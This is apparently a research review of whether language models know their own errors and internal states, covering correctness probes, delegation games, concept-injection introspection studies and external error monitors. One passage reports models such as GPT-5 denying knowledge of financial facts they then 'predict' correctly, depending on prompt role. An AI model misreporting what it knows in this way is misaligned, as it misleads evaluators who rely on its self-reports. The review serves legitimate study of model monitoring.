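A probe that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones could be detecting whether the model rates each answer as right, rather than whether the answer is right. The two usually match, so the probe's success alone doesn't show that the network represents the truth of its answers.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model believes it is, by collecting cases in which the two conflict. Four open models, each with up to 14 billion weights, answered mathematics problems and film trivia questions eight times each. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, chose one right and one wrong answer to each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu counted only verdicts in which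 the model gave yes or no a probability of at least 70%. In one illustration, the model wrongly answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14, then gives an 86% probability that this is correct.

| | Model judges it right | Model judges it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The usual way to find a direction for truth is to subtract the average activations of D from those of A. But A and D differ in two ways, as a little algebra shows:

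A − D = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] + ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first half compares answers that differ in the model's verdict but not in correctness, and the second half does the reverse. A probe that detects truth should score B above C, while one that detects the verdict should score C above B.

After the early layers, the probes usually scored C higher. Lu also built a direction from correctness labels alone. When this direction was fitted on mathematics and tested on films, or the reverse, it followed the verdict in all eight comparisons. The half of the formula that isolates the verdict also worked across subjects in every model, but the half that isolates correctness scored below chance each time. Lu took the activations at the end of the answer, before asking for a verdict, so the network already contained information that predicted its later verdict.

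This finding complicates both sides' positions. A stable representation of the model's own judgment is information about the model, so it is closer to a self-model than a truth detector would be. But it does not reveal errors that the model would stand by. For those errors, Quattrociocchi and colleagues may be roughly right that nothing inside these models marks the false statement as false, or at least nothing that generalizes across subjects.

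The conflict cases are a selected group, and Lu doesn't claim to measure how common they are. In ordinary use, the verdict is correct more often than not, so a probe that follows it will still be a fair guide to correctness.

### Letting a model pass the question on

A model asked how confident it is can imitate either the sure or the unsure people whose writing it was trained on, a problem that probes avoid. Researchers who study animals avoid it too, because they can't ask a monkey how confident it is. Instead, they let it skip trials and see whether it skips the ones it would have failed.

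In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) turned this idea into a game for language models. Each model first took a test of graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones. In the game, it saw how a fictional teammate had done on 50 other questions. For each new question, it could answer or delegate to the teammate. The goal was to get as many right as possible as a team, and stating a level of confidence would not have helped.

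A model might delegate whenever a question looks hard, which takes no self-knowledge. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer it, controlling for the question's subject, length, answer type and similar cues. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect use of self-knowledge, and 0 would mean none.

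Many of the 17 models scored significantly above zero, but the highest score on any set of questions was 0.3. Success on the earlier test is a noisy measure of confidence, since a model can be right by luck. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured confidence by how widely those probabilities had been spread over the answer options, and the best model then scored nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better than older ones. The newest tested were from August 2025, so current models may well score higher.

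The models often relied on poor cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

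Not all the low team scores reflect weak monitoring, since some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. GPT-4o failed there because it answered too often, whereas two older Claude models failed because they delegated too often. Most of the models showed significant self-knowledge on all four sets of questions, with a maximum of 0.32, on a measure that ignores where a model sets its threshold for answering. Some of these models could therefore tell, to a modest degree, which questions they would get right, but failed at control because they set that threshold in the wrong place.

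Ackerman used a second game to test whether models know what they will say, which is different from estimating whether they will be right. A model learns that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to choose another. If it can work out what it would have said, it can avoid saying it again. Since any change of wording makes models switch some answers, Ackerman compared the results with a version that described the earlier response as "lost in transmission". Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. In the ICLR 2026 summary, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose success on both sets of questions couldn't be explained by a simpler strategy, such as choosing at random. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so the two abilities seem to be separate.

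Ackerman grants that developers may have trained some models to expect difficulty with certain kinds of question, and that the experiments may not have removed every other surface cue. A model that used such cues would have a self-model of a sort, but without privileged access. Experiments on whether models can observe their own activations also have problems. Shiller (2026), *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year's work on concept injection and calls the results "fairly messy".

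### Does self-knowledge grow with ability?

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) compared five models on three sets of questions and found that the most accurate models were not consistently the best judges of their own answers. This suggests that self-knowledge is not simply a by-product of competence. The table shows the largest contrast, between GPT-4.1 and Ministral 3, which has only three billion weights. Confidence in the table is the probability the model assigns to "True" after a single answer, as in the earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues.

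| Questions | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Ministral 3: right | Ministral 3: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| Academic subjects | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| Medical entrance exams | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

On the medical questions, the small model got fewer than half as many right, but its confidence was just as informative. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can produce confidence estimates as reliable as those of much larger ones. But the scores are low for both models, and all but one fall below the usual range Yona and colleagues found in published work. The claim of equal reliability also relies on picking the best of nine scoring methods for each model and set of questions after seeing the results, which inflates all the scores.

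Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with larger models judging their answers better. Another of their results may help reconcile the two findings. Answers from small models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the judging, presumably because weak models make more blatant mistakes. A small model may therefore get a respectable score because its answers are easier to judge. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* also argues against a simple link between a model's ability and the quality of its confidence, and finds that this quality depends on where the model's competence comes from.

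The two studies also report different effects from including "none of the above" among the options. Kadavath and colleagues found that it made models less accurate and less well calibrated, because they were reluctant to choose it. Kapikiran and colleagues didn't let models choose it, and only recorded its probability as a sign that a model found all its own candidate answers inadequate. This improved discrimination in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that the option's probability can help identify wrong answers even if models tend to avoid choosing it.

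### Knowing and claiming to know

The studies so far mostly test whether models can spot their errors. A model can also fail to recognize what it knows, which matters to anyone testing whether AI can forecast markets. If a model already knows a share's price in January 2021, "predicting" it doesn't test forecasting. Some researchers therefore ask the model what it knows and discard the cases it says it knows.

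Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether this works. They assembled 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model first chose the right value from a short list. A separate prompt showed each value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know. To limit lucky hits, they measured accuracy on only 1,340 facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. Random guessing would get about 27% of those 1,340 right.

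| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when claiming to know | Right when denying it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know far fewer facts than its accuracy implied. The claims cover all 2,226 facts. On the 1,340 used to measure accuracy, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was not far above chance.

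The claims still carried information, because every model was more accurate on facts it claimed to know. A simple rule, such as claiming to know older facts and denying knowledge of recent ones, could explain part of that difference. Qian and colleagues therefore compared accuracy among facts from the same short period. The difference shrank to 18 points for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek, but was still 39 points for GPT-4o and 28 for Llama. It was too small to distinguish from zero only for Qwen3-8B. So most of these models had some information about which individual facts they knew, beyond how recent the facts were.

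How a model used that knowledge depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for a prediction, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome already in 39% of cases. When the prompt also told it to answer as if it were just before the event, the figure fell to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. In one case GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" it correctly as 55.51. The role the model was instructed to play determined what it claimed about itself.

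"Know" is a vague word, and a model might reasonably not claim to know a share price it half remembers. That would explain why GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices but picked the right one 59% of the time. The explanation is less convincing for the overall result. Among facts from the period that GPT-5's knowledge covers, it was right on 75% of those it denied knowing, against 33% for facts from later dates. A test that used only the facts GPT-5 denied knowing would therefore still be testing its memory.

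Llama has a different fault. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know things until early 2023. Meta says the model's training data ends in December 2023. Qian and colleagues suggest that models stop claiming knowledge at a date they believe to be their limit, which may not be when their knowledge runs out.

### Knowing which model one is

A model's belief about where its training data ends is knowledge of itself as a system, like knowing its name, size or general level of ability. This is different from confidence in a particular answer, and neither requires the other. A model could have a good sense of which dates it is likely to get wrong without knowing who made it, and a system prompt can give a model its exact name and version without making it any better at spotting a wrong date.

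Models are bad at even the basics of this second kind of self-knowledge. The March 2026 post *some models don't identify with their official name* reports that DeepSeek V3 identifies itself as ChatGPT, and that Kimi K2.5 responded to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were. They correctly identified their family, but not their version or whether they were the small or large model in a series.

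They also misjudged their abilities, with recent models unexpectedly underestimating themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its smallest, gave similar estimates of their own score on an index of general capability. When Variengien then gave models access to the web and let them write and run code to test themselves, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a model released after that.

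Variengien describes these as quick experimental results and suggests that models' ideas of themselves may come more from pretraining text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. Models solve millions of very hard problems during reinforcement learning, but they seem not to know afterwards that they did.

Cash and colleagues (2025) also found poor updating. Chatbots in their study remained overconfident even after performing poorly on a task, whereas a person who has just failed a test would normally expect to do less well on the next one.

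In these studies, models are often too sure of single answers but underestimate their general ability, and GPT-5 denied knowing prices that it could pick out correctly. Uniform overconfidence would not produce all three errors. Models more likely answer these questions from different sources, such as the activations a question produces, the text they learned from, and the role the prompt gives them. Confidence in the particular answer matters most for hallucination, and it also has the best evidence of a usable signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, stated confidence levels that matched its uncertainty better than chance before any special training.

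### What would decide between "absent" and "weak"

Extending the comparison between models A and B could settle much of this. Researchers would take many pairs of models with similar overall accuracy and keep the questions that only one model in each pair answers correctly. They would measure each model's confidence before it answers, using a probe that doesn't change the model's weights, and test the probe on topics it wasn't trained on.

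If models were no more confident on their own questions than on their partners', their apparent self-knowledge would just be a sense of which questions are hard in general. If adjusting the signal also didn't change which questions they declined, "absent" would be the right description. "Present but weak" would be right if they were somewhat more confident on their own questions and adjusting the signal changed what they declined.

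The existing results lean towards "weak". Models A and B differed in the right direction, but only by six points and only after retraining. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku affected what the model declined to answer, but the researchers showed this for only a handful of names, and the signal may have reflected how famous those names were.

Errors would be hardest to detect on questions that a model gets wrong in the same way every time. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* describes ten open models that learned to predict their own accuracy. On questions like those in training, their confidence tracked whether they were right. In other subjects, it tracked only how consistent their answers were, and by that measure a model that always gives the same wrong date looks certain. If no signal in any model could separate such errors from equally consistent right answers, a model's confidence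 could warn of errors only on questions it answers inconsistently.

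## Whether models can observe their own internal states

A confidence signal or a known-name circuit can lead a model to decline a question even if the model can't accurately report on either. Introspection is a further ability, which in this debate means learning about one's own states in a way that outsiders can't (privileged access) and then reporting them. Several groups have found signs of it in language models, but others reply that the models could have passed the same tests without it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

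### Accurate reports that need no access

A model can learn an accurate self-description from training alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. The statement is true, but the model makes it because it was trained to, not because it inspected its own architecture. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) argues that a model wasn't introspecting when it described how it had produced some "creative" writing. Writers' accounts of drafting and revising are common on the web, so a model can adapt one regardless of what happened in its own activations.

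A model can also learn about itself by reading its own output. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked. A high temperature makes the text strange, so a model that has just written a strange sentence may correctly infer that its temperature is high. Comșa and Shanahan propose that a report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. The temperature report qualifies because the setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. But anyone who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion.

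Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, call this kind of definition "lightweight" and propose a stricter one. It requires the model's way of finding out about its state to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In one experiment, they had models judge the temperature at which they had written a sentence, and compared those judgments with the judgments of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Access to its own temperature setting should have given the writer an advantage, but it had none. They conclude that models can seem to introspect by the lightweight definition while failing the stricter one.

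### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, compared how well two models predicted the behaviour of one of them. They asked a model hypothetical questions about itself, such as what the second character of its response would be if someone asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They checked the prediction by giving it the list in a separate chat. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning, so it couldn't write out the answer and then read off the letter.

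Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On six kinds of task that neither had trained on, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, scored about 17 percentage points lower when predicting Llama. Every model in the study predicted itself better than the other models trained to predict it did.

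A second experiment changed a model's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers. The model's predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, although it had seen no examples of predictions about that behaviour. The predictions therefore can't all have come from a memorized description of the old behaviour. But the advantage held only on simple tasks. The models struggled to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories, and training them to predict themselves didn't make them better at related tasks like coordinating with copies of themselves.

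*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model might predict its own behavior better than a differently trained model can only because it resembles itself more, and that a similar model might have predicted it just as well. After controlling for how similar the models were, the study found that a model's judgments about which sentences are grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of comparable models.

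Even a real advantage in predicting itself could come from something simpler than a model observing its internal state. People can find out whether they would laugh at a joke by telling it to themselves. A model could likewise compute its response without writing it down, then take the second letter from the result. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism and call it self-simulation. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of them agreed with a critic that it was quite possible and said they weren't claiming that models do something "very self-aware and sophisticated". They added that the result wasn't obvious, because it is easy to run experiments in which a model has no advantage in predicting itself.

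Lindsey would call self-simulation, a model's ability to predict its own answers, "self-modelling" and keep "introspection" for access to internal states. Self-simulation would do little to reduce hallucination, since a model can predict its answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

### Injecting a concept and asking whether the model notices

Lindsey's own experiments, first published in late 2025, start from a state that the researcher has put there, so it's possible to check the model's report against it. To get an activation pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. The next step was to add this pattern at one layer:

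h(ℓ) → h(ℓ) + strength × pattern

During the injection, the model answered a prompt saying that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asking whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the concept, stay coherent, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own text, for example after noticing that it has written about dust.

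Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. Models that had only been pretrained succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms, so post-training seems to matter.

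In some failures, the injected concept still appeared in the response. With "ocean" injected, the model once wrote that it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The results also depended on telling the model about the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 responses suggested introspection.

Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, which suggests that injections don't simply push the model towards yes. Random patterns also worked less well, as the model detected only nine of 100 even at four times the strength.

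In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the response, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the response didn't have this effect. The model apparently compares its response with earlier activations that represent what it was about to say. Of the injection results, this comes closest to a check that could catch mistakes, but it would only catch words the model hadn't intended to say, not false statements it believed.

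Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes by a path that doesn't include the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as the model's own. For example, the model must represent having a thought about dust, not just have an impulse to say "dust". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement. The simplest mechanism Lindsey proposes is one that detects when activations differ from what would be expected in the context.

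### A signal that the output hides

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tightened the design and used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a chat, and stopped injecting it before they asked about it. The text of the chat was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the response had to come from what the model had stored while processing the first exchange. They also measured the probability of "yes" directly, which reveals effects too small to see in a sample of responses.

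When the prompt only described the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a text explaining how a transformer's later steps can draw on its earlier activations, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The other results make it doubtful that the text taught the model how to observe its own internal states. Over 24 different prompts, accuracy ranged from chance level to 84%. The best prompt combined meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Falsely telling the model that researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as giving it the true description. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory text cut accuracy from 75% to 38%, because the model reported an injection in 97% of the trials without one. The text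 may mainly weaken a trained reluctance to claim inner states, one of the explanations Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider.

Measurements inside the network fit this explanation. The researchers applied the network's final matrix to earlier layers to see which token each layer favoured. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. They also cite work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which features that respond to signs of an injection suppress other features that produce a "no" by default. Removing the activation pattern for refusal from that model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Similarly, specific features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-name circuit switch off a default refusal.

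Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of the concepts and looked at which number layer 62 favoured. Perfect choices would carry 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) of information about the concept. The actual choices carried 1.66 bits with the best prompt and 1.05 with the explanatory text. Random noise could not produce these results. But with the explanatory text, layer 62 favoured "programming" 43% of the time, though only one in nine injections was about programming, and it almost never picked cats or bread.

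### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers instead looked for the part of a model's ordinary activity that the model can report. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), draws a comparison with people, who can describe where they plan to shop but don't notice the brain circuits that adjust their posture. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared store that many specialized processes can read.

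To look for such a store in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying the activations by J(ℓ) and then by the network's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means the activations tend to make the model output that token at some point, whatever the context. When someone asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" scored high in the intermediate layers.

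Only a few of these word-like patterns are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. The information a model can report therefore seems to overlap with the information it uses to reason, while most of its processing is involved in neither. Some of the patterns look like self-monitoring. "Damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, and "BUT" appeared when the researchers had started its response with words that went against its preferences.

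If these patterns also guide behaviour, then training what a model would say about its thoughts should change what it does. The researchers tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They trained the model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but they didn't train its behaviour in the same situations without the interruption. That behaviour still improved measurably. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in those situations, and removing these patterns largely undid the improvement. The experiment was about ethical conduct, so it doesn't show whether a model that learned to admit doubt when interrupted would also hedge when nobody interrupts.

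In a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) distinguish two properties that a global workspace gives a system. Global availability lets the system select a piece of information for flexible further processing, and self-monitoring lets it gather information about itself and use that in its reasoning. The first doesn't guarantee the second. A date can be in the workspace, ready to be written down, without any sign of whether it is right. Dehaene and Naccache are excited that something like a workspace emerged even though neither the architecture nor the training explicitly provided for one. Aaronson could cite this to support his claim that nobody has to build such things in.

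### Tests that a model can pass without introspecting

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which rules out reports that cues in the input could explain. The other is second-order computation, which requires the network to represent its own state as a state. A model that judges whether a text is positive or negative takes the answer from its activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Similarly, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large could detect injections reliably without representing the network's state as a state.

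Singh and colleagues first re-examined the experiments in which Ji-An and Xiong reported that models can learn to describe their own activations. In these experiments, a model is given sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's activations, and has to label new sentences. But the labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could infer them from what the sentences meant. Singh and colleagues instead trained the probe on shuffled labels, which gave a direction in the activations unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that was given only the tokens' embeddings did at least as well as the model.

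They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model predicts how strongly its activations favour each of two conflicting answers, such as Paris and Rome for the capital of France. A classifier that saw only the names matched or beat the models. On one measure, for example, it scored 57% and Gemma 3 27B scored 48%. This shows that the task can be solved without privileged access, but it doesn't prove that the models relied on the names, because the classifier learned from far more examples than they did.

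Concept injection meets the first condition by design. But every trial in Lindsey's main experiment was either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in none of the normal trials and 11% of the injected ones, rates similar to Claude's. But it reported one in 49% of the third kind.

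They then let the models choose "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's responses to one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | Model says nothing happened | Model says injection | Model says prompt manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

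Llama usually detected something unusual after an injection, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. It still reported an injection more often after a real one (40%) than after an obsessive prompt (17%), though the results varied a lot between concepts. With the other wording, it chose "injection" too often and performed near chance.

Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two interventions apart. They had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested. They also acknowledge that passing their test wouldn't establish second-order computation, and they offer no direct test for it. No result so far could have met their second condition, so it is hard to use it to judge any experiment.

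### Replies and reruns

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting", not a dedicated ability to monitor one's own states. A signal that something is unusual, with no information about what, can't pick the right concept from a list. They add that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses prompt manipulation with injection may have detected a change but mistaken its source. However, they haven't tested whether their own signal distinguishes the two. They also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that being able to read a concept off the activations shows that the injection's effects have persisted, not that the model has recognized them.

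The two groups also got different results from the same model. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found weak detection, with 55% accuracy, when the prompt only described the experiment. But accuracy rose to 79–94% when they added any of their five background texts, one of which was about gardening. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

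*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests that anomaly detection may be part of how a model reports on its internal states, rather than a rival explanation for those reports. In models trained to report simple signals in their activations, the components that detect anomalies are also responsible for reporting signals that arise naturally in the network. The study leaves open whether models have privileged access to their internal states without such training.

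Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. The experiment trained GPT-4o to choose between, for example, two condos or two refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features. The training text didn't include the weights, but the model's reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, compared with 0.10 without the training. General knowledge about what people want in a refrigerator can't explain this. But the model may have learned each person's preferences as facts during training and later recalled them, without observing how it made any particular choice.

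On 4 December 2026, Shiller published reruns of the injection experiments on a wide range of models, and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller also examined how a model's accuracy relates to its tendency, as an AI assistant, to deny having mental states. Shiller concludes that such complicating factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are closed models that outsiders can't examine, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers inside the companies. This verdict depends partly on Shiller's starting view that we shouldn't assume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who expected introspection would interpret the same messy results more generously.

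### Is it introspection or only self-monitoring?

Some philosophers would deny that any of this is introspection, whatever the experiments find. One of their arguments is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A laptop measures the temperature of its processor and slows down when it gets hot, but nobody says that the laptop introspects. Yet it would qualify under a definition that requires only self-monitoring that helps to control behaviour. A defender could answer that introspection is about mental states, which laptops don't have, but whether language models have them is just as controversial.

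Another argument against self-observation is that models can be wrong about which system they are describing. People who report a headache can't be wrong about whose headache it is, even if they are wrong about its cause. A model's statements about itself often rest on public text about language models, which would support the same statements about a different system. Models that introduce themselves as a competitor's product misidentify themselves in this way. The argument is weaker against the injection experiments, especially the one in which the chat text was identical with and without an injection.

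Finally, some argue that models can't introspect because introspection requires a subject that persists over time, and a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. That requirement seems too strict for momentary states, since people with severe amnesia can still report a headache.

### Estimating one's errors without introspection

A model may not need introspection in the strict sense to predict when it is likely to be wrong. Lindsey makes this point about the known-name circuit, in which the mechanism that detects familiar names seems to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. The model can therefore answer questions about its knowledge without examining the activations that contain it. Similarly, Singh and colleagues note psychologists' finding that people can judge how well they have memorized something from shallow cues, such as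 how familiar it seems, rather than by accessing the memory itself.

A rule similar to the one that reports large activations could make a model write "I'm not sure" whenever its probabilities were spread over many different dates. This rule would fail the second-order condition, because nothing in it represents the model's doubt as doubt, but it would still warn users of some errors and help them decide whether to look up the date.

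Introspection also wouldn't be enough to stop hallucination. A model could accurately report that it represents the year as 1887 with high confidence, when the right year is 1878. Neither Lindsey nor Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether models that are better at detecting injections make fewer factual errors.

Singh and colleagues say that one thing that would strengthen the case for introspection is evidence that a model uses information about its own processing for calibration, hedging or control. A learned self-model also has to use such information for these purposes.

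Whether a model has privileged access to its own states affects which model developers would use to monitor its errors. If an outside model can predict those errors as well as the model itself can, developers could use the outside model as the monitor and leave the first one unchanged. They would have a reason to get the warning from the model itself only if it had better information about its own errors than any outside model.

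## What happened when self-modelling was added

If language models hallucinate because they lack a self-model, adding one should reduce hallucination. Researchers have run several versions of this experiment since 2024, though few of them call it that. They have attached small networks that read a model's activations, changed the training reward to favor accurate confidence, made models check their own work, and told a model in its prompt where its self-knowledge fails.

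Better estimates of a model's reliability don't reduce its errors until something acts on them, so better monitoring and fewer false answers are separate results. A model trained on its own exam results may learn only that it is bad at chemistry, which won't help it estimate its reliability in history. Results on subjects left out of the training are therefore the most informative.

### A network that reads the activations

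The most literal way to add a self-model is to attach a part whose only job is to judge the rest of the model. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) describe one, called Gnosis, in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* It has about five million parameters and attaches to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. Gnosis takes the final layer's activations at every token and the attention weights from every layer, compresses both to a fixed size, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is right.

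Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They checked the answers against the key and trained Gnosis to predict which were right. The whole process cost about $25 for the largest model, which has 20 billion weights.

The table compares Gnosis's AUROC with that of the better of two simple measures based on token probabilities. The trivia questions are new ones from the collection used in training. The academic questions come from a benchmark that Gnosis was not trained on.

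| Model | Trivia: token probabilities | Trivia: Gnosis | Academic: token probabilities | Academic: Gnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Gnosis kept its lead on the academic questions, but for the three Qwen models the lead shrank to 4 to 8 points, down from 15 to 23. On competition mathematics it scored between 0.85 and 0.96. It usually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model that judged the same answers from outside, but Gemini did better on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics, for example, scoring 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85.

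The warning signs are spread over the whole response. A simpler probe that read only the last token of Qwen3 1.7B's answer scored 0.71 on trivia, compared with 0.87 for Gnosis. Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after 40% of a response as at the end, so the signs appear early.

Much of what Gnosis detects isn't specific to one model. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged the 4B Thinking model's answers almost as well as that model's own Gnosis did, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.89 on trivia and 0.81 compared with 0.82 on the academic questions. It transferred less well between models that write in different styles, and Ghasemabadi and Niu don't expect it to work for unrelated architectures.

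Gnosis monitors the language model for errors but does not pass its score back to the model, which therefore writes the same false answers as before. Ghasemabadi and Niu suggest stopping a response when the score drops or passing the question to a stronger model, but their main results measure how well Gnosis detects errors, not how many fewer errors reach users.

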